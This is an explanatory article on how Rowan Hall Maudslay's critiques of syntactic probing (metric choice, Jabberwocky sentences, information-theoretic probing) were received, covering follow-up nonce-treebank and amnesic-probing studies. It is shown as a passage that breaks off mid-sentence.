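# How Rowan Hall Maudslay's critiques of probing were received in interpretability research

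## What probes are and what Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected to

Probing is a method for studying what a neural language model has learned. A researcher runs text through the model, records the numbers it computes for each word, and trains a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers. Researchers have used probes to look for parts of speech, word forms, sentence length and, above all, grammatical structure. When a probe recovers the structure of sentences accurately, they usually conclude that the language model encodes syntax. In three papers published in 2020 and 2021, a small group of researchers, most of them at Cambridge, questioned how probing experiments support such conclusions.

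Rowan Hall Maudslay was first author of two of these papers and co-author of the third. He was a computer scientist at Cambridge, and by 2021 he was also affiliated with ETH Zürich. According to the University of Cambridge, he later moved from researching the interpretability of neural networks to researching metaphor and analogy.

### Representations, probes and parse trees

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every word, called the word's representation, and passes it to the next layer. The large version of BERT, the Google model that dominates this literature, has 24 layers, each with 1,024 numbers per word. The same word gets different numbers in different sentences. The numbers have no labels such as "noun" or "subject of the verb", so researchers can't read grammar directly from them.

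Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes probing with two functions. The original model *f* takes a text *x* and produces a representation *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) at layer *l*. The probe *g* takes that representation and predicts a property *z*. Researchers train *g* on text that people have annotated with *z*, without changing *f*, then measure how well *g* predicts *z* on text outside the training set.

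For syntax, the property is usually a dependency tree, in which every word except the main one is attached to another word. A subject and an object, for example, are both attached to their verb. Linguists have annotated large collections of sentences, called treebanks, in this way, and the Universal Dependencies project applies one annotation scheme across many languages. Hewitt's 2019 blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The word "store" is next to "was", but the chef is the one who is out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away.

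The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the shortest path between them. These distances determine the whole tree except the direction of its links, because you can redraw the tree by joining every pair of words at distance 1.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, built their probe on this fact. They asked whether tree distance appears as ordinary geometric distance between representations, once a suitable matrix has picked out the relevant part of the space. If **h**<sub>i</sub> is the representation of word *w*<sub>i</sub>, the distance is

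$$d_B(w_i,w_j)=\left\lVert B\mathbf{h}_i-B\mathbf{h}_j\right\rVert$$

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line length. The structural probe multiplies both representations by the matrix *B*, which is the only thing it learns, and measures the distance between the results. In practice, Hewitt and Manning fitted the square of this distance to the tree distance because the square gave better results.

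They scored the probe in two ways. For the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), they joined all the words of a sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted the percentage of correct links. For the distance Spearman correlation (DSpr), they measured how well the predicted distances put pairs of words in the right order, from near to far. The best layer of BERT-large by UUAS reached 82.5%, with a DSpr of 0.86. A baseline that joined each word to its neighbour reached 48.9% and 0.58, and a network with random weights on top of simple word representations reached 59.8% and 0.73. Hewitt and Manning took these results as evidence that entire syntax trees are implicit in the models' geometry. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses their design, fitting a separate matrix with 64 rows at each layer of a language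 model.

Researchers in this field rely heavily on the inference that if a probe succeeds, the model encodes syntax. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models in *The Grammar of Transformers*, and credit the structural probe with making probing popular. They illustrate the inference with parts of speech: if a classifier can recover them from a layer, then the layer encodes them. Of the 147 probing-based studies whose outcomes they checked, 85% reported recovering syntactic information.

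Hewitt was more careful about this step than many of his readers. He concedes in his blog post that a probe can show only whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a form that particular probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it. Belinkov found in his survey that researchers have treated a good score as a sign of a representation's quality, its readability or the extractability of its information, often without defining these terms. A probe score also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

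Researchers already knew that the step could fail if a large enough probe with enough training data learned the task by itself, because its score would then reflect the probe more than the model. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang had proposed a check called the control task, in which the researcher randomises the labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Most researchers also kept their probes small, though *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which Hall Maudslay co-authored, argued for choosing the best-scoring probe regardless of its size. The two papers he led raise problems that remain however small the probe is.

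### Two probes, two metrics, opposite results

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked what purpose the structural probe's new design served. Parsers, which are programs that recover parse trees, had existed for decades, and so had standard ways of training them. Hewitt and Manning had used none of these, and the new design did not make their probe any simpler.

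To find out, they built a rival, the perceptron probe. It is a simple parser that uses the same distance function *d*<sub>B</sub> and learns the same matrix *B*, so neither probe has more capacity than the other. The two differ only in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. With Δ for the true tree distance, the structural probe's loss on one sentence is

$$\ell_{\text{structural}}=\sum_{i<j}\left|\,\Delta(w_i,w_j)-d_B(w_i,w_j)^2\,\right|$$

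Every pair of words contributes, including pairs at opposite ends of the tree. (A further division by the square of the sentence length keeps long sentences from dominating.) The perceptron probe's loss is

$$\ell_{\text{perceptron}}=\sum_{(i,j)\in t}d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'}d_B(w_i,w_j)$$

Here *t* is the correct tree and *t′* ranges over all possible trees on the same words. The first sum adds up the predicted lengths of the links in the correct tree, and the second does the same for the tree with the smallest total. When that tree is the correct one, the two sums cancel and the loss is zero.

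So the perceptron probe can reach a perfect loss while capturing very little about distance. It only has to place linked words near each other and other words further away, because the search for the shortest tree then finds the links. The structural probe also has to predict the distances between words that are far apart in the tree.

A small example shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose that a sentence has four words and its tree is a chain, A–B–C–D. A probe predicts a distance of 1 between neighbours, 2.2 for A–C and for B–D, and 1.44 for A–D. (These are squared distances, as in the structural probe. Four points on a sheet of paper can have them: A and D both stand above the line from B to C and lean slightly outwards.)

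| Pairs | True distance | Predicted distance | True rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A–C, B–D | 2 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| A–D | 3 | 1.44 | 6 | 4 |

The shortest tree uses the three links of length 1, which are the correct ones, so UUAS is 100% and the perceptron loss is zero. The structural loss is 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.56 = 1.96 before dividing for sentence length, and most of it comes from the pair A–D. The predicted distance between the two ends of the chain is smaller than the predicted distance between words two links apart, and the rank correlation over the six pairs is 0.8. (Hewitt and Manning computed the correlation for each word and then averaged, which gives a somewhat different figure, also below 1.) If we replace the predicted distances with the number of links between words in the predicted tree, the distances become 1, 2 and 3 and the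 correlation rises to 1.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran the comparison on the final layer of multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They used Universal Dependencies treebanks for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine, and the perceptron probe did especially badly on this metric in Japanese and Arabic.

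They then applied the repair from the end of the example, recomputing every distance from the predicted tree. The gap in DSpr almost vanished, averaging 0.0006 over the nine languages in favour of the perceptron probe. Most of the structural probe's advantage had therefore come from information that the perceptron probe had not been trained to learn. But the perceptron probe's large lead in correct links produced no visible lead in the recomputed distances, perhaps because one wrong link can change the distances between many pairs of words.

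Measured by UUAS, the older parsing method found more syntax in BERT than the structural probe had, so these results don't count against the model. But the ranking of the two probes reversed depending on the metric, even though the representations and distance function were the same. A single score therefore doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the method of measurement. Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that anyone who proposes a new metric should justify it, and should keep that work separate from claims about a particular model. They saw no reason to prefer DSpr to UUAS in advance and tentatively recommended UUAS, which parsing researchers have long used and understand well. They also argued that, apart from some limit on complexity, a probe for syntax need not differ from a parser.

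Hewitt and Manning had anticipated part of this. Their reviewers had suggested simply probing for the word that each word depends on. They replied that they were testing a much stricter hypothesis than syntactic knowledge in general, that the space encodes the distance between every pair of words. DSpr is the natural measure for that hypothesis, and a parser that sorts pairs into "near" and "far" tests something weaker. They also argued that distance matters because a verb must agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them, and the subject is closer to the verb in the tree than those nouns are. This provides part of the justification that Hall Maudslay and colleagues asked for, but Hewitt's blog post illustrates the point with only four sentences and leaves a proper study to later work.

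One reviewer of the 2020 paper made the related argument that a parser's success cannot show that trees were already in the representations, because its loss has the idea of a tree built into it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, only converted into tables of distances. This seems right as far as it goes, since both probes learn from human annotation rather than discovering trees unaided.

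### Syntax without meaning

The second objection concerns the text on which researchers test probes. In ordinary sentences, grammar and meaning are correlated. Someone who sees the words "chef", "food" and "cooked" in any order can guess which is the subject and which is the object without knowing any grammar. Representations contain a lot of information about meaning, so a probe could predict grammatical structure in the same way.

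Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences that keep their grammar but lose most of their meaning, which they called Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The invented words came from the ARC Nonword Database, which contains 358,534 one-syllable strings that look like English but mean nothing. They took a subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility and added regular English endings with hand-written rules, which gave them 1,361 different word forms. They then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test portion of an English treebank at random with invented words of the same grammatical form, wherever they had one. For example, "The cook walks to the shops" might become "The blick prones to the dorbs". Articles, prepositions, word order and the parse tree stay the same, so the original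 sentence's annotation is still correct for the new one.

They trained the structural probe and the perceptron probe on normal sentences, then tested each on the normal and Jabberwocky versions of the same test set. The language models were the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the structural probe by DSpr and the perceptron probe by UUAS, to match what each probe learns to do.

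They also needed baselines that do not model syntax. Two of these were representations without context: the models' input layer, which encodes only a word and its position, and standard word vectors joined to BERT's position information. Two more ignored the words altogether, so each scores exactly the same on real sentences and nonsense ones. "Path" links each word to the next one. "Majority" returns a tree made from the links most common in training sentences of the same length.

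Every probe on the three language models did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences. With the perceptron probe, scores fell by an average of 15.4 UUAS points. All three models still scored above the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than the word vectors with position information.

The structural probe's results were less encouraging. BERT's lead over the Majority baseline fell 53%, from 0.078 DSpr on normal text to 0.037 on Jabberwocky text. RoBERTa's lead fell 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next. Whether GPT-2 beats a trivial guess therefore depends on the choice of probe and metric, the same difficulty that arose in the 2020 paper.

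Maudslay and Cotterell build the following argument on these results:

1. Whether a sentence is grammatical is a separate matter from whether it means anything. Their example is Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is well formed and nonsensical.
2. A claim that a model encodes syntax therefore needs evidence that separates syntax from meaning.
3. If a probe extracts syntax alone, its score should not fall when invented words replace real ones and the tree stays the same.
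4. The scores fell, for both probes and all three models.
5. So the probes rely in part on meaning, and their scores on ordinary text cannot support claims about syntax.

The first premise belongs to the generative tradition in linguistics, and a linguist from another school might dispute it, but it matches what people usually mean when they say that a model "knows syntax", as opposed to knowing which words tend to go together. The second premise explains why the objection applies to probes but not to practical parsers. An engineer who wants accurate parses of real text has no reason to mind if the parser uses meaning, but probing papers are about what a model knows, so it matters where the probe's score comes from. Maudslay and Cotterell note that researchers who test models by comparing the probabilities assigned to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences had already taken care over this,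 while most of those who used syntactic probes had not.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. A probe trained only on representations of real words may perform badly on those of invented words simply because they are unlike its training data. The experiment cannot distinguish this from reliance on meaning, and later researchers returned to the question with other kinds of nonce data. The experiment still supports a weaker conclusion, that a probe's score on ordinary text does not show how much of that score comes from syntax. Anyone who cites such a score is responsible for separating the contribution of syntax from that of meaning.

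Maudslay and Cotterell aimed this criticism as much at the readers of probing papers as at their authors. They quote two 2020 papers that cite probing studies, including Hewitt and Manning's, as having found "great abilities" or "impressive degrees" of syntactic structure, and add that the claims in the studies themselves were more reserved.

They also doubted that better scores on nonsense sentences would be enough. The probes recover trees without directions or labels, and a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind. Some are far more common than others, which is why the Majority baseline does so well. With directions and the 36 labels of Universal Dependencies, there are just over a billion possible trees, so a probe is much less likely to find the right one by chance.

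Maudslay and Cotterell state that they draw no conclusion about whether models such as BERT encode syntax, because the fall in scores may reflect a weakness of the probes. They think a fair test of the models would require training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences too, but they did not have enough invented words to do this.

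## How surveys and follow-up experiments used the objections

The two papers Hall Maudslay led are about how to interpret a probe's score. He was also third author of *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), which is about what the score is supposed to measure. In it, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues observed that researchers often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation holds about a linguistic property. They took this description literally and worked out its implications.

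### Probing as an estimate of information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits and calls the amount entropy, written *H*. Let *T* be the property, for example a word's part of speech, and *R* the word's representation. The mutual information between them is

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the part of speech before we know anything about the word, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know its representation. Nobody can calculate the second term exactly, because it depends on the true probability of each part of speech given each representation. But a probe estimates these probabilities. Its cross-entropy, *H*<sub>q</sub>, is low when it gives the correct labels a high probability, and it always equals the true remaining uncertainty plus an error that is zero or more. Using it in place of the true term therefore gives a lower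 bound:

$$H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)\;\le\;I(T;R)$$

A better probe has a smaller error, so its bound is closer to the truth. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex it is. This contradicted the usual advice to keep probes small. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or the probe has "just learned the task". There is no difference between these on the information-theoretic view, because a probe can reduce the uncertainty about labels in new sentences only if the representations carry information about them.

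Pimentel and colleagues also disagreed with Hewitt and Liang's remedy, the control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Hewitt and Liang subtracted a probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one, called the difference selectivity, and recommended probes that are both accurate and selective. Pimentel and colleagues objected that a control task looks little like language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

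Their alternative, the control function, changes the representation instead of the labels. Their control functions replace BERT's representation of a word with a vector that is the same in every sentence. They called the resulting loss of mutual information the "gain", because it measures what BERT's use of context adds.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 networks for each estimate and keeping the best. The stronger of their two main controls was fastText, a standard set of word vectors. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and the probe on fastText to 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels such as "subject" and "object", it beat fastText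 in all eleven, but its largest gain was about 12%, in English. They inferred that part of speech is a poor subject for probing, since it can be identified for most words without context.

In the other six languages the estimated gain for part of speech was slightly negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's representation of a word also identifies the word. They attributed the negative estimates to limited training data, which left the probe on BERT with a larger error than the probe on fastText. This difference in error weakens the experiment more than they acknowledge. The argument about bounds applies to each estimate separately but not to the difference between two of them, so the 12% is how much more these probes extracted from BERT than from fastText, not an upper limit on what BERT contains.

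A short proof in the same paper raises a deeper problem. Processing a sentence cannot add information to it, so BERT's representations cannot tell us more about the sentence's syntax than the sentence itself. They cannot tell us less either, as long as no two sentences produce the same representations, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. If *S* is the sentence, it follows that

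$$I(T;S)=I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$$

The equation holds whether or not BERT has learned anything, and even an encrypted copy of a sentence satisfies it. Following the advice to use the best probe would therefore lead, with a perfect probe, to a measure of how much a sentence reveals about its own grammar, which depends on the language and not on BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and proposed that researchers study how easily information can be extracted instead of how much there is. They did not define ease of extraction, but they pointed out that counting a probe's layers cannot measure it, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough.

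All this appears to conflict with *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, in which Hall Maudslay and colleagues accepted that a probe for syntax needs some limit on its complexity. All five of its authors also co-wrote Pimentel and colleagues' paper, which appeared at the same conference. The two papers can be reconciled if they answer different questions. Limiting the probe only worsens an estimate of total information. But asking whether the information has a form that another system could easily use implies some limit, and Pimentel and colleagues grant that many advocates of simple probes had this question in mind. Hewitt and Manning, for example, claimed that tree distance appears as geometric distance, and a larger probe that recovered the trees in some other way would not test that claim.

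### What Belinkov's survey took up

In his survey, Belinkov used the paper by Pimentel and colleagues much more than the two that Hall Maudslay led. He cites it for the definition of probing as estimating mutual information, for control functions, and for the argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate. He also reports a reply by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), who compared control functions with control tasks and found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. If they are right, the objections to control tasks matter less in practice than Pimentel and colleagues thought, because researchers would usually choose the same probe with either method.

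Belinkov describes two attempts to measure a probe's complexity instead of fixing it in advance. Voita and Titov (2020) calculated how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the representations, a measure that reflects both the probe's performance and its complexity. Later in 2020, Pimentel and a partly different group of co-authors argued that researchers should report accuracy over a range of complexities and look for probes that are both simple and accurate. This position is closer to the metric paper's than to "always use the best probe". Belinkov recommends measuring complexity if the question is how easily a property can be extracted, and reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity when proposing a new probe.

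Belinkov cites *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* once, in a list of studies that favour simple probes such as linear classifiers. This fairly describes one of the paper's assumptions but leaves out its finding that the choice of metric determines which probe scores higher. That finding would clearly fit in the survey, since Belinkov mentions metrics in his introduction as one target of criticism, and he warns, citing Hewitt and Liang, that a ranking of two representations may reverse under another measure.

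His survey does not cite the Jabberwocky paper. Timing may be part of the reason, since he submitted the survey in March 2021 and the paper appeared at a conference that year. But he revised the survey that July, and the published version cites another paper from the same conference. He says that the effect of the probing dataset, including its size and composition, is not well studied and needs more careful investigation. Maudslay and Cotterell had just run an experiment on this, so the survey agrees with them but shows no sign of their influence.

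### Nonsense made from real words

The Jabberwocky paper had a more direct effect on later experiments. Its weakness was that a probe might fail on invented words simply because the language model had never seen them. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, cited the paper for the danger of mistaking meaning for syntax, and avoided its weakness by making nonsense from real words. For every word in the Penn Treebank, a large collection of annotated English text, they recorded its part of speech, its relation to the word it depends on, and its relations to the words that depend on it. They then replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that had occurred with the same part of speech and relations. "The Dutch publishing group", for example, became "a Dutch snaking group". Nearly all the replacements would have appeared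 in the model's training data, so it would have learned how they are used.

They probed for constituency trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases, such as a noun phrase inside a verb phrase. To rebuild a whole tree, they trained three linear classifiers on the representations of neighbouring words. They scored the result by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the probe finds. RoBERTa scored 82.6 on ordinary text and 72.8 after they replaced two thirds of the words. The scores of the three other models, BERT, DistilBERT and XLNet, fell by between 10 and 11 points.

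The second figure comes from probes that were also trained on nonsense. Maudslay and Cotterell had wanted to run a similar test but didn't have enough invented words. Training on nonsense also makes the comparison with a baseline informative. A version of BERT with random weights scored 51.4 on ordinary text and 44.7 on the nonsense, so RoBERTa's lead over it shrank only from 31.2 points to 28.1. In the Jabberwocky experiment, by contrast, BERT's lead over the Majority baseline fell by more than half with the structural probe.

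Arps and colleagues noted that their drop was smaller than the earlier one and pointed to the familiar words as a difference between the studies. That may explain the smaller drop, but the studies also differ in the kind of tree, the metric and the text used to train the probes, so the two drops are not directly comparable. Probes trained on the nonsense also did better on ordinary text (78.3 for RoBERTa) than on more nonsense of the same kind. The researchers suggested that the probes may still have used meaning, or that some of the altered sentences may have been ungrammatical. At least some were ungrammatical, since one of the paper's own examples contains the words "did rejected".

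They also argued that probes use different parts of the representation for syntax and for meaning. They ranked the individual numbers in the representations by their importance to the probe, and only 21% of the top tenth for ordinary text were also in the top tenth for the more heavily altered text. This is weak evidence, because the overlap between the two altered versions was only 27%, although meaning was disrupted in both, and because they found that almost any 20 to 30% of the numbers was enough for a probe to reach full accuracy on the simpler tasks.

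### Grammatical nonsense in five languages

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2024), Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues objected that earlier nonce data, including Maudslay and Cotterell's, did not guarantee grammatical sentences. For example, an invented verb might replace one that needs an object, with nothing to show that the new verb needs one too. Arps and colleagues replaced only nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names, chose replacements by grammatical context as before, and added rules for each language, such as changing "an" to "a" in English when "bicycle" replaces "apple". They produced treebanks in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian.

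Native speakers judged a sample of the resulting sentences in three of the languages. They accepted 73% of the German sentences as grammatical, 78% of the English and 87% of the French, compared with 10%, 36% and 0% for an older method that matched only parts of speech and word forms. This is a large improvement, but the samples were small (30 sentences in French), and rejection rates of 13% to 27% don't fit well with the researchers' statement that errors are rare.

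The probing experiment used DepProbe, a linear probe that predicts directed trees with labelled links, which Maudslay and Cotterell had thought a better test. As in the Jabberwocky experiment, the probes were trained only on ordinary text. The table shows the labelled attachment score, the percentage of words for which the probe predicts both the link and its label correctly. Multilingual BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, while mGPT, a multilingual relative of GPT-2, processes text from left to right.

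| Language | Multilingual BERT, ordinary text | Points lost on nonce text | mGPT, ordinary text | Points lost on nonce text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 | 53.4 | 13.5 |
| English | 67.9 | 4.1 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 6.7 |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 8.1 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

On the nonce text, multilingual BERT kept between 85% and 96% of its score, and mGPT kept between 75% and 91%. Every probe still beat the baselines, which included networks with random weights, by at least 15.9 points. The losses were also small in English-only models: RoBERTa dropped 4.0 points from 64.0, and GPT-2 dropped 4.6 from 47.1. GPT-2 had fallen below a trivial baseline in the Jabberwocky experiment, but here it already scored far below RoBERTa on ordinary text, so most of its weakness was not due to the loss of meaning.

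Arps and colleagues say both that these findings confirm Maudslay and Cotterell's and that the probe seems to learn syntax independently of meaning. The first claim is right about the direction of the effect, since scores fell in every language and for every model. Part of a score on ordinary text therefore depends on which words appear together, which makes the second claim too strong, but that part looks much smaller than the Jabberwocky results suggested. Another experiment helps explain the difference. When the researchers chose replacements by part of speech and the language rules alone, ignoring the links between words, the probes did worse than on the more careful nonce text. So at least some of the fall with cruder data comes from damage to the grammar, while Maudslay and Cotterell's argument had counted all of it as reliance on meaning.

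Nonce treebanks replace a noun that was the subject of a verb with another noun that has been a subject somewhere in the treebank. If some nouns are subjects more often than others, for example because they refer to people, the replacement may still give the probe a clue. Jabberwocky sentences remove such clues by using invented words. They therefore probably exaggerate how much a probe depends on meaning, while nonce treebanks may understate it.

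### The 2026 review and the decline of probing

Graichen and colleagues include all three of Hall Maudslay's papers among the 337 articles in their systematic review, but they do not discuss any of them in the main text. When they mention that models often do worse on rare or invented words, they cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, and they list the reasons for the worse performance as an open question.

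Graichen and colleagues' review counted 85% of 147 probing studies as successful, based on whether each study reported that its probe had recovered syntactic information. The earlier objections apply to this figure, because a study would still count as a success if its probe relied partly on meaning, or if it succeeded on one metric but would have failed on another. Graichen and colleagues also suspect that journals and conferences favour positive results. They found that probing succeeds about equally often for every kind of syntactic phenomenon, whereas tests of models' behaviour show clear differences between easy and hard ones. If probe scores closely followed how well a model handles syntax, one would expect probing to show the same differences.

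The review also reports that probing methods lost ground to others over the years, "possibly due to the growing awareness of their limitations". A footnote connects this with Belinkov's survey, which appeared in a journal in 2022. The number of probing studies of bidirectional models such as BERT fell from 27 that year to 11 in 2023.

There are other explanations for that fall. Research on syntax in language models peaked in 2022, so a smaller number of studies of every kind is to be expected in 2023. Researchers were also moving from bidirectional models to left-to-right ones in these years, and the two figures cover only bidirectional models. The date of the survey doesn't settle the matter either, since a version of it was available in 2021, a year before the count of 27. (A delay of a year or two between reading a criticism and publishing something different would be normal, so this isn't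 evidence against an effect.)

Probing's share of the work fell as well as its total, which favours the review's suggestion because a general decline would not explain a falling share. But the share depends on how Graichen and colleagues sorted the studies. They classed any study of a model's internal workings as "mechanistic", even if it also used a probe, and probing was one of the two most common methods in that group. Graichen and colleagues would therefore have stopped counting a researcher's work as probing if the researcher responded to the criticism by adding an intervention to a probing experiment, even though the work still used a probe.

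Tracing any of the decline in probing to Hall Maudslay is harder still. Belinkov's survey may have put researchers off probing, but it does not mention the Jabberwocky experiment, and it lists the metric paper among those in favor of simple probes. Of the three papers, only the one on information theory could have contributed much through the survey.

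## Whether a model uses what a probe finds

Researchers who added interventions to their probing experiments were responding to a different problem from the ones Hall Maudslay raised. Getting from a good probe score to the conclusion that a model uses syntax takes three claims:

1. A probe can read the property from the representation.
2. The probe reads that property and not another one correlated with it.
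3. The model uses the property to produce its output.

Hall Maudslay's papers mainly concern the second claim. The Jabberwocky experiment did not alter any representations to see how the models' output would change. Other researchers developed the objection to the third claim. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also distinguishes the two problems, noting that a probe for part of speech might be detecting word frequency, and that even if it isn't, later layers may never use what it finds.

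A toy model shows how the third claim can fail when the first two hold. Suppose that a model represents a sentence by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and then chooses the verb "is" or "are". The first number is +1 if the subject is feminine and −1 if it is masculine. The model chooses "are" if *b* is positive and "is" if *b* is negative, regardless of *a*. A probe can predict gender from *a* with 100% accuracy. But if we set *a* to zero in every sentence, the model chooses the same verbs as before, so it encodes gender but does not use it.

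### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created a similar situation in trained networks. They trained the networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each property they probed, they built a training set in which that property never varied. One set had 69,652 pairs of sentences, all in the past tense. Tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart, so the task did not require learning it.

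They then compared these networks with others trained on equally large samples of ordinary data. In one type of recurrent network, a probe for tense scored 82.8% when the network had been trained on the past tense alone and 82.9% when it had been trained on ordinary data, where guessing would score 50%. A probe for whether the subject was singular or plural scored 78.8% and 79.5%.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on a large amount of text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the tense scores fell to about 63%, but the two kinds of training still gave nearly the same result.

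The researchers sorted the sentences automatically, and their tense labels agreed with existing ones only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses probably got into the past-tense set. A second experiment avoided this weakness. The task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a "c" much better than chance, although the "c" was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this information.

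Ravichander and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy does not show what a model relies on. They thought probes were still useful for building another system on the representations, since that requires knowing what is in them but not why. They also suggested that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly describes probing as giving an upper limit on the information a model could use. This limit holds only if the probe can extract everything the model can, and a linear probe may miss information that later layers can use.

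### Changing or removing what the probe found

To test the third claim directly, researchers have to change the representation. Belinkov contrasts two studies that did this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained probes to predict from its internal state whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the network later chose the wrong verb, the probes often did badly as early as the subject. So the researchers paused the network after the subject, adjusted its state slightly to bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct answer, and let it continue. The network's accuracy in choosing the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences made from real words, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, so the effect did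 not depend on the sentences making sense. They concluded that probes can find features that the network uses.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's representations. They trained a linear probe on the final layer, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time.

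| Property removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Word prediction afterwards (%) | After deleting as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
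| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes found phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, yet deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting each property hurt performance, though six is a small sample. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information.

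Their positive findings are not equally well supported. The evidence for parts of speech is good, because deleting them did far more damage than deleting random directions. They also concluded that dependency labels are important for predicting words, but to delete those labels they had removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing almost any 738 would have ruined the model. In a second version, they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, and accuracy was 4.7% whether they deleted dependency labels or random directions.

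The finding about phrase boundaries applies only to the final layer. Deleting information about them from some of the middle layers did reduce accuracy when the word was hidden, so BERT may use that information there and no longer need it by the final layer.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Giulianelli and colleagues showed that one kind of probe found something that one network uses, and Elazar and colleagues showed that not every probe does. Neither result justifies inferring from a probe's score alone that a network uses what the probe finds.

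### Following grammatical number through BERT

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) combined probing, deletion and a test of behaviour in one procedure. Tiago Pimentel and Ryan Cotterell, who co-wrote it, had also co-written Hall Maudslay's 2020 papers. Lasri and colleagues cite *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* only as an example of ordinary probing, but the information-theory paper is part of their motivation. They argue that if BERT's representations contain as much information as the sentence itself, it is unclear what probing alone can show.

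They began with a task that requires the property in question. In "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", BERT has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go" for the missing verb, which requires identifying "boy" as singular. Earlier work had shown that BERT does this well, so it must use grammatical number somehow.

Next they checked that a linear probe could read grammatical number from each of BERT's 12 layers. For nouns and visible verbs, the probe removed nearly all the uncertainty about it in every layer. For a hidden verb, the probe could find nothing at the input, because the model had not yet combined the gap with the other words. The information then built up over the first seven layers.

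They then deleted number with the method of Elazar and colleagues. If **r** is a word's representation and **θ** is the list of weights that the probe has learned, one round of deletion gives

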